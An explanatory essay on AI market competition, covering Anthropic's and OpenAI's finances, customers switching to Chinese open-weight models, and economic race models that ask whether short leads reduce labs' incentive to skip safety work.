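According to the prospectus, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, a tenth less than the roughly $6 billion it would have risen without those reductions. The $600 million doesn't account for customers who went elsewhere, whom no company can easily count.

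The operating loss isn't a sign of a price war either. It includes a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company mainly blamed the cost of short-term computing. Excluding the donations and payments in shares, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

Serving customers is also a fairly small part of what Anthropic spends. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Running models for customers cost $2.4 billion, and computing for research and future models cost $9.7 billion. Anthropic therefore made a large profit on its current models and spent most of it on developing new ones. A price cut could leave the current models profitable and still make it hard for Anthropic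 to afford that development.

OpenAI's position looks weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI disputes that it has stopped growing. In the third quarter it took in about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to the technology site The Next Web.

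Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over the same period. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could cover one bad year but not several.

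In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, three and a half times its current revenue. Altman's figure is a year old and plans of this size change, so it gives only a sense of scale.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than it sold in that quarter. The company told investors that it must expand revenue quickly to meet its commitments and expects its growth rate to decline.

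### Do customers switch?

Customers who build software on AI models can usually switch models easily. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) studied these customers using OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to models from many companies. New models gained users rapidly, and their use levelled off within weeks. Some took customers from rivals, while others mainly brought in new users. Many apps used several models at once, which economists call multi-homing.

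Fradkin concludes that models differ enough for their sellers to keep some power over prices. But if customers adopt new models within weeks, a leader can win them during a lead of a few months and lose them just as fast to a rival's next release. Banks and insurers are presumably slower to switch than OpenRouter's users, who have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

A follow-up by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), estimates that when prices fall, demand rises by a slightly larger percentage, at least in the short run. If the price elasticity is 1.1, a 10% price cut raises use by about 12% and revenue by about 1%. The seller then earns roughly the same revenue but has to process more tokens. The long-run response may be much larger, since lower prices encourage people to build products that would not have been profitable before.

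In April 2026 Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to spending data from the payments company Ramp, cited by Axios. OpenAI had the highest-scoring public model at the time, so businesses were not simply buying the top-ranked model.

They have also been moving some of their work to Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into the practice. The chairmen obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. Their report found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as frontier models, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance (House Homeland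 Security Committee, 2026).

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

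Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer anything. They downloaded the models and paid only for the computing. So a follower can take business from OpenAI or Anthropic without earning any revenue from it, and market shares based on spending will understate how much business the leaders have lost.

Three companies are not a representative sample, and the chairmen were arguing for keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems and building up American alternatives (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). But the companies' own accounts show that large American businesses now trust these models with large volumes of routine work. Cursor's use of them is more worrying for Anthropic, which counts coding among its main markets.

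The committees doubt that such low prices will last. They say Chinese developers are running at heavy losses, supported by state investors and subsidised computing, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. But a company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it under the old licence, so these changes would mostly affect later models.

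### What a leader can keep

A leader can charge a premium while its model does something valuable that cheaper ones can't. Once they catch up, it needs a better model to keep charging that premium. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter may show what happens when the next model disappoints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. He writes that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

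Growth rates fall as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic's revenue also grew less in dollars, by $5.4 billion compared with almost $7 billion the quarter before. A shortage of computing or a seasonal dip in business use could also have slowed growth, so one quarter isn't enough to identify the cause. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Products built around a model protect its developer's earnings better than the model itself does. In late 2025, Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests, but they judged Opus the better choice for getting work done. Anthropic had spent months improving Claude Code, the software that lets its models edit files, run programs and check the results. A rival that distils a model's answers doesn't learn from them how to build this software, though it can study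 and imitate the product.

Habit also helps a leader keep its earnings once customers have built their work around its product. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic still needs to embed itself so deeply in its customers' work that leaving becomes almost impossible. Anthropic has been trying to move businesses on to multi-year contracts with minimum spending, but it offers lower prices in return, so it is giving up part of its premium to keep them.

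Slow switching also helps open-weight models keep customers. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. That is longer than many estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, so an American developer that regained a clear lead might lose it before DoorDash finished switching.

Computing capacity is harder to copy than a model or a product. A company that signed long contracts early can now serve customers more cheaply than one that has to rent chips at short notice, and Anthropic plans to replace its short-term capacity with its own dedicated infrastructure. This advantage is smaller against open-weight models, because dozens of hosting companies can each supply some of the computing. Capacity commitments also constrain the leader, because Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not anyone uses the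 capacity, so each new model has to attract enough paying work to fill it.

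## When does a short lead remove the reason to rush?

A lead of a few months can be worth billions of dollars, as Anthropic's revenue suggests. But a company that hurries to get one may skip tests, release a model that harms its customers, or pay for research that a follower would get for free. A short lead removes the reason to rush only if these drawbacks outweigh what the lead is worth.

### The calming argument

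Rushing makes sense when arriving second is much worse than arriving first. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an economics paper, gives the general rule that competition becomes a race when the first inventor earns a substantial premium. Patents are the extreme case, because an inventor who is a day late may lose most of the reward. But if rivals can match a new AI model within months, the developer that comes second loses only a few months of extra sales, so it can take the time to finish its tests. It also has less to fear from a rival that skips them, so the mutual fear in Schelling's burglar story should fade too.

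*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mainly argues that competition can push AI companies to neglect safety. It grants that this would be less likely if being first brought little or no advantage, because speed would then be worth less. The paper doesn't predict whether the advantage will be that small, and it analyzes the more pessimistic case, in which the advantage is at least moderate.

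They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't all cut corners on safety. They answer that regulation, lawsuits and customers make those companies pay for their failures. AI companies bear less of the cost of theirs, so even a small reward for speed might make them hurry.

### What models predict when copying is easy

Easy copying can remove the reason to rush and even make firms delay. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) describes two firms that each decide when to launch a new product. The first to launch has the market to itself until the second follows. Both firms rush to be first if copying is expensive, but if it is very cheap, each waits for the other to go first and pay for the development. At a critical cost of copying between these extremes,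 firms neither rush nor hold back.

Waiting is more likely in markets that grow fast and unpredictably, as the AI market does, because the option to delay is worth more there. But the economic model has only two firms and one product, and no other firms can enter the market. An AI developer that skips building one AI model may also be less prepared to build the next.

Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI safety in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it reaches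 the goal earlier.

| Reward for speed | Computing spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prize depends on arrival date | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize depends half as strongly on arrival date | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize does not depend on arrival date | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs share every finding at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

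The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their computing on research. The table therefore doesn't measure how dangerous AI is, but it does show that a modest reward for speed can have a large effect. By Gan's formula, a lab that arrives four months before both its rivals has a 40% chance of the prize, against 33% if all three arrive together, and that difference is enough to keep them all racing.

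Instant sharing slows the three labs more than removing the reward for speed does. A lab working separately takes into account only a third of the danger it adds, but when the labs share everything, its research moves all three forward, so it takes the whole danger into account.

Real followers take months to catch up, and Gan notes that any delay in sharing restores part of the contest, so the AI market is not close to the case in the bottom row. Labs also slow down less if they think the danger is smaller. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, labs with no reward for speed still use 5.2% of their computing for research, about 16 times as much as in the main case.

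### Do latecomers win?

Business history gives the calming argument some support. In *Colonizers and Consolidators*, Markides and Geroski studied 20 new markets, from cars and tyres to mobile phones, and found that the early entrants almost never ended up dominating. Charles Stack, an Ohio bookseller, started the first online bookshop in 1991, four years before Amazon entered the market. More than 1,000 firms made cars in the United States at some point between 1885 and 1908, but only seven were left by the late 1950s.

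They argue that this happens because customers can't say what they want from a new kind of product until they have used it. Many firms therefore try different designs, and most of these firms disappear once one design becomes standard. The eventual winners are good at different things, such as large-scale production, branding and distribution.

Research by Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, supports Lieberman's point that fast-moving technology is hard on pioneers. But latecomers need to bring something new. Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage* reports that pioneers get more repeat purchases and faster sales growth than late entrants that don't innovate.

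This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it concerns who wins in the end, not whether anyone should hurry. A company can let others invent a product and still race to dominate the market for it. Amazon, for example, came late to online bookselling but then had strong reasons to grow before its rivals did.

In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC that the company's strategy was to "play a very tight second". He thought it was cheaper to build models three to six months behind the frontier, NBC San Diego reported. But Microsoft had not chosen this position freely. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence and limited the size of the models it could train. By June 2026 it was hurrying to build its own frontier models, according to Semafor's *Microsoft's AI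 chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*.

### A small chance of a lasting lead

All of this assumes that the lead is temporary. To include the possibility that it isn't, suppose a developer rushes when

*r* × *T* + *q* × *W* > *c*

Here *r* is the extra gain from each month in the lead, *T* is the number of months the lead lasts, *q* is the chance that it becomes permanent, and *W* is the value of a permanent lead. The expected loss from rushing is *c*. The gains are relative to coming second, so *W* includes whatever the developer would lose if a rival got the permanent lead.

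Let *r* be 1, so that everything is measured in months of ordinary gain, and let *W* be 1,000. Suppose rushing adds a 1% chance of an accident in which the developer would lose 500, so *c* is 5. The table shows the gain from rushing.

| Chance of a permanent lead (*q*) | Gain if the lead lasts 4 months | Gain if it lasts 2 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 3 |
| 0.4% | 8 | 6 |
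| 1% | 14 | 12 |
| 5% | 54 | 52 |

If there is no chance of a permanent lead, the developer waits, because 4 is less than 5. If the chance is 0.4%, the permanent lead adds another 4, and the developer rushes. Halving the length of the temporary lead then no longer changes the decision. Even if rivals normally caught up at once (*T* = 0), rushing would still be worthwhile for any *q* above 0.5%. A short lead therefore calms the race only if *q* is close to zero.

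How close depends on *W*, and 1,000 may be too high for a company. If a permanent lead paid the same each month as a temporary one, *W* would be 400 at a discount rate of 3% a year, or 120 at 10%. At 120, *q* would have to be 3.3% to match the value of a four-month lead. At these discount rates, *W* could reach 1,000 only if a permanent leader earned more each month than a temporary one, which seems plausible if its rivals gave up.

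For governments, *W* could be far larger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between countries with a "winner's advantage" that ranges from nothing to winner-takes-all. This advantage depends partly on how hostile the countries are and how quickly the winner can turn its AI into military power. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind a rival as intolerable.

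### How small is the chance?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the fullest case that *q* is small. They write mainly about states gaining a large enough lead to dominate others, and they doubt that a small lead would be enough. If AI capability rises through a series of levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

A large lead would also be hard to build. Extra computing and data may bring diminishing improvements, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. Rivals can distil the leader's models and may be able to steal them, since AI companies' security is not good enough to keep out a determined state. A state about to lose permanently could sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres.

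Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. Security might improve, and better algorithms might let a leader pull away, especially if its AI helped design them. But they argue that such rapid progress would make it more likely that nobody stayed in control.

They use a simple game to show how these arguments change the incentives. In the table, higher numbers are better for the side making the choice.

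| | Racing view: rival holds back | Racing view: rival races | Revised: rival holds back | Revised: rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

On the racing view, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive lead is hard to get, and the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, because of the risks. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

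That is true only in the strict sense. In the revised game, racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore also depends on their claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of racing if one holds back. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If racing raises that chance to 40%, racing is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so holding back is better. If it raises the chance only to 25%, racing is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, so racing is better. They intend their numbers only as a ranking, so the exact threshold means little. But with these payoffs, the difficulty of making a lead decisive isn't enough by itself to stop a race.

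We can't tell from past leads how large *q* is. The company with the highest-scoring public model changed five times between September 2024 and September 2026, so none of those five leads was permanent. But even if each had had a one-in-four chance of becoming permanent, there would have been a 24% chance that none did. If *q* were 0.4%, we would expect only about one lead in 250 to last. *q* may also be rising, if AI is starting to speed up AI research.

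### The lead a developer expects

Developers act on the lead they expect, which may be much longer than the average past lead. In the example above, a developer that expected to stay ahead for 12 months would gain 12 by rushing, more than the 5 it would lose, even with no chance of a permanent lead. If rivals then caught up in four months, rushing would turn out to be a mistake, but the developer would already have skipped the tests.

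A developer has some reason to expect an unusually long lead, because it knows about its own unreleased work but not its rivals'. Secrecy can also make a long lead easier to get, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and both risk disaster if the leading one gets too far ahead of safety research. When a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The longer the rival takes to respond, the more the firm gains by breaking a mutual slowdown.

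OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all seen rivals pass them, which ought to make them doubt that their next lead will last much longer than the previous one. But each new model gives its developer a fresh reason to think this lead will last, and anyone who hopes for a permanent lead is already counting on being an exception. Reducing secrecy is a more practical answer. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms find it easier to go slowly together when they can see each other's internal capabilities.

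### Companies that can't afford to wait

The calming argument also depends on a company being able to survive coming second. A company with heavy debts, or large bills for computing it has promised to buy, may not survive it. Suppose the company is worth 500 on the scale used above, and being four months behind its rivals would add a 2% chance of bankruptcy. Avoiding that risk is worth 10, more than twice the ordinary gain from a four-month lead. The company would rush even if it were sure its lead would be short.

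This may apply to the specialist AI companies. In late 2025, Fortune reported forecasts that Anthropic would break even in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030, so both expected to depend on investors for years. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is also evidence for this. It found that falling behind drove unsafe development when participants played a two-player AI race.

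The danger may be smaller than it looks. By its own accounts, Anthropic had enough cash and credit in 2026 to get through a bad year, so a few months in second place probably wouldn't bankrupt it directly. The greater risk is that investors lose confidence and stop funding it. Rushing can also make bankruptcy more likely, because it forces a company to rent computing at short notice and high prices.

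Companies with other sources of income can wait more easily. Lieberman advises giants to be fast followers but thinks a small start-up's only good option is to pioneer a market or a niche within it. Alphabet and Microsoft could lose a few months in AI and still earn money from search advertising or office software, while OpenAI has no comparable business.

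## Why might close rivals race harder?

A company that could accept coming second may still speed up when a rival draws level, because a little extra effort is then most likely to decide who wins. Economists have studied this effect in races for patents and, more recently, in races to build AI. Most of their models predict that companies hurry more when rivals are close, but in some, close rivals can also slow down together.

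### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 that goes to the first to make two discoveries. Each round ends when one firm makes a discovery, and a firm's chance of making it equals its share of what the two spend in that round. The table shows what they spend if each responds as well as it can to the other's spending.

| Discoveries so far | First firm spends | Second firm spends | Total |
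| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None each | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| First firm one ahead | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| One each | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

When each firm has made one discovery, the next one decides the race. Each firm has 100 at stake and spends 25, so its expected profit is 50 − 25 = 25. A firm that is one discovery behind has only 25 at stake, because the next discovery would just bring it level. The leader has 75 at stake, because it gets 100 if it makes the next discovery and is left in a level race worth 25 if its rival does. Both therefore spend less than they would if they were level, and the follower spends the least.

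In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader in a more general race also tries harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro likewise found that both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983), describes conditions under which even the smallest head start can keep rivals out. If the leader can match any extra effort by the follower, the follower would spend money and still lose, so it gives up and the leader no longer needs to hurry. The follower has a reason to stay in if it can leapfrog, meaning that one success could put it ahead of the leader.

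AI developers have overtaken each other often enough that falling a few weeks behind has been no reason to give up. On this theory, they should race hard.

Laboratory experiments partly support the idea that close rivals race harder. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people at random, varied their starting positions, and found that average effort was highest among those who were tied. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, falling behind made players act less safely, and players also reacted to what their opponent had just done.

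These results are compatible, because effort and recklessness are different things. A follower with little chance of winning has little reason to spend more, but it also has little to lose from a gamble that might let it catch up. A clear lead could make the leader calmer and the follower more reckless. However, in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Highly hostile states may behave differently.

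### Racing to escape competition

A patent race ends when somebody wins, but AI companies release one model after another, so a theory of repeated innovation may fit them better. Philippe Aghion and colleagues proposed a theory in which firms innovate to pull ahead of their competitors in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005).

Suppose a firm earns 10 if it is a step ahead of its rival and nothing if it is a step behind. Its earnings when they are level depend on how fiercely they compete on price.

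| | Mild price competition | Fierce price competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit when level | 6 | 1 |
| Gain from pulling ahead | 4 | 9 |
| Gain from catching up | 6 | 1 |

When competition is fierce, evenly matched firms earn almost no profit, so each has more to gain from pulling ahead. A firm that is behind has less to gain from innovating, because catching up would only bring it into a price war. In data on British industries, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, which is consistent with the two effects combined.

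The leading AI companies fit this theory fairly well, because each needs a better model to restore its premium once rivals catch up. The race therefore has no end point, and each developer must keep improving its models as fast as it can to hold its position.

But the gain from pulling ahead lasts only as long as the lead does. If rivals matched every new model within days, the 9 in the table would hardly be worth having, and the leaders would have less reason to invest. A lead of a few months seems to keep companies under pressure while still lasting long enough to be profitable.

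The theory fits AI laggards less well. Chinese developers keep catching up even though new abilities sell for little by the time they reach them. This may be because following costs little and the state supports them.

### A lead as a budget for safety

None of these theories includes the danger that the product itself might cause a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added this danger in an early model of an AI race that later researchers have built on.

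In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

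When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team:

safety = lead / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 and an enmity of 1. The second team gets nothing if the first succeeds, so it is willing to drop every precaution, which gives it a score of 1.3. To stay ahead, the leader can have a safety level of at most 0.2, and at that level the chance of disaster is 80%. If the second team's capability were 0.7, the leader could have a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%. The leader can therefore take fewer precautions without losing its lead when its rival is closer.

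With less enmity, the same lead allows more safety. At *e* = 0.5, the lead of 0.2 is enough for a safety level of 0.4. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.2. A rival's success is worth half as much to it as its own, so it prefers the 40% chance that the leader succeeds.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas for μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

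| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the best two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

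Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities adds to the danger. Teams that know they are in a close race can see that cutting corners would change the result, so they cut more than teams that don't know anyone's capability and can't tell whether it would matter.

### Does openness use up the slack?

Nick Bostrom, one of the three, applied the same reasoning to sharing research in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argues that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the frontier, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

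His example is an AI that needs six months of extra work to make it safe after it is otherwise finished. A team that did this work with rivals close behind might lose the lead to a less careful team. The same problem would arise if a precaution made the leader's system worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. With a long lead, the team could accept the slower system while it looked for a better method.

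Bostrom was writing about published research and code, but distillation also narrows leads. By most estimates from 2026, a leader that paused for six months would have lost much or all of its advantage over the best open-weight models. Another American company would probably have overtaken it well before that.

He also thought openness makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI, and he favoured sharing safety techniques. But he doubted that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, since systems built from the same code might all have the same flaw.

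Gan comes close to the opposite conclusion, because the labs in Gan's model slow down when they share every finding at once. Those labs are identical, so instant sharing prevents any of them from getting ahead. Bostrom, by contrast, was worried about sharing that shortens the lead without removing it and helps developers less cautious than the leader. Gan accepts that private research would bring back some of the race, and leaves foreign rivals out of the model. Distillation takes months and helps foreign rivals, so Bostrom's case is closer to the AI market.

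### When close rivals can slow down together

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. This allows pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so safety work can keep up.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good, and the risk either stays the same or grows as the firm gets further ahead. Until then, a firm at capability *A* facing a rival at capability *B* earns

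profit = exp(α*A* − β*B*)

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but equal progress makes both richer.

In one of the paper's examples, rescaled here so that time runs in years, α is 0.2, β is 0.1, *g* is 0.5 and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If two level firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, or 10% a year. If they pace along the safety threshold, they move at half speed and profits grow by 5% a year, but without any risk. Counted in years of current profit, the two choices are worth

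- pacing: 1 / (0.30 − 0.05) = 4
- racing: 1 / (0.30 − 0.10 + λ)

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. The two values are equal when λ is 5%. In general, firms that are tied at the safety threshold do at least as well by pacing together when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth they give up by slowing down. In the example, they give up 5% a year, so slowing down is worthwhile if it removes a risk of at least 5% a year.

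Whether they actually pace also depends on a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, which is 10% here. An outcome is stable if neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

| Effective hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Stable outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year | 4.00 | 4.35 | Racing only |
| 9% a year | 4.00 | 3.45 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 4.00 | 3.13 | Pacing only |

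At 3%, pacing cannot last. A firm that stops pacing and races gets at least 4.35 whatever its rival does, because the rival cannot go faster than a firm that is racing.

At 9%, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can make that happen alone. Suppose the leader is a year of full-speed work ahead and slows to the safety threshold, which lets its rival catch up in two years. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for two years of safety and ends up with 3.40, compared with 3.45 if it had raced throughout. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar.

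At 12%, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable.

AI companies' leaders talk as if they were in the middle case. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

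Firms in the model also accept very large risks, because they count their own lost profits but not the harm to anyone else. The faster their profits grow, the more risk they accept. If pacing reduced two companies' profit growth by 50 percentage points a year, it would be worthwhile for them only if racing carried a hazard of at least 50% a year. A company that cared about wider harm would slow down sooner.

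In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a close rival isn't necessarily a problem. Two tied firms near the safety threshold can pace together at once, whereas a leader first has to let its rival catch up. The follower even has a reason to race until it draws level, since the leader is less willing to wait for a slower follower. In this respect, the paper's model is more favourable to short leads than the others.

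But if the firms are too far above the safety threshold, they race on, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to disaster for too long. Faster safety work helps by reducing the growth they have to give up. If *g* were 0.8 in the example, the two cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%.

### What hidden capabilities change

Secrecy makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain, and a second version of the model gives a rough idea of how much secrecy would make it unsustainable. In this version, firms hide each new capability for a fixed time before deploying it. With *g* at 0.5 and a delay of one year, a firm that breaks the slowdown gains half a year of full-speed progress on its rival before the rival finds out. It keeps this lead even if the rival then races too.

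If the risk is the same at any level above the safety threshold and the other numbers are unchanged, the paper's formula gives the longest delay at which the firms can still pace together.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay |
| --- | --- |
| 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% a year | 5 months |
| 6% a year | 10.5 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

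The six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its announcement were a short delay by the standards of the table, but the limits depend on how fast the market moves. If every yearly rate in the example, including the hazard, were ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long. Five months would become about two weeks, and a few weeks of secrecy could matter a good deal.

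Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an evaluator such as the nonprofit METR work inside the company. However quickly firms see each other's progress, it remains a stable outcome for them all to race, so revealing progress makes a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee it.

This is nearly the opposite of the finding that teams are safer when they know less about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so learning that the race is close can only make them hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond if they see a rival speed up. I think the second model is more realistic, because AI companies release models every few weeks and watch each other closely.

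*Racing to Ruin* gives a more mixed account of transparency. In its model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, they may race until disaster.

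Between these extremes, each firm would like its rival to stop first. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. More transparency can therefore make an early stop unstable, until a further increase makes it stable again. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a firm that never stops, both race to disaster in every equilibrium.

### Do more rivals make the race faster?

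Quick matching can also increase the number of companies near the frontier. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, 2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe when it arrives is higher.

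When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Suppose every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 50% if a particular firm stays out. That firm's expected result is then −50. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 52%, but the firm gets a one-in-five chance of winning a prize of 40 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected result is −52 + 0.48 × 0.2 × 40, or about −48. The firm does slightly better by joining, even though it would prefer that no firm raced.

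Giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival earlier, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that with few competitors, extra resources can improve safety because firms use some of them for precautions. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe.

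Gan also finds that the race is faster with more labs, although in that model each lab has its own computing power, so a newcomer doesn't take any from the others.

| Number of labs | Computing spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

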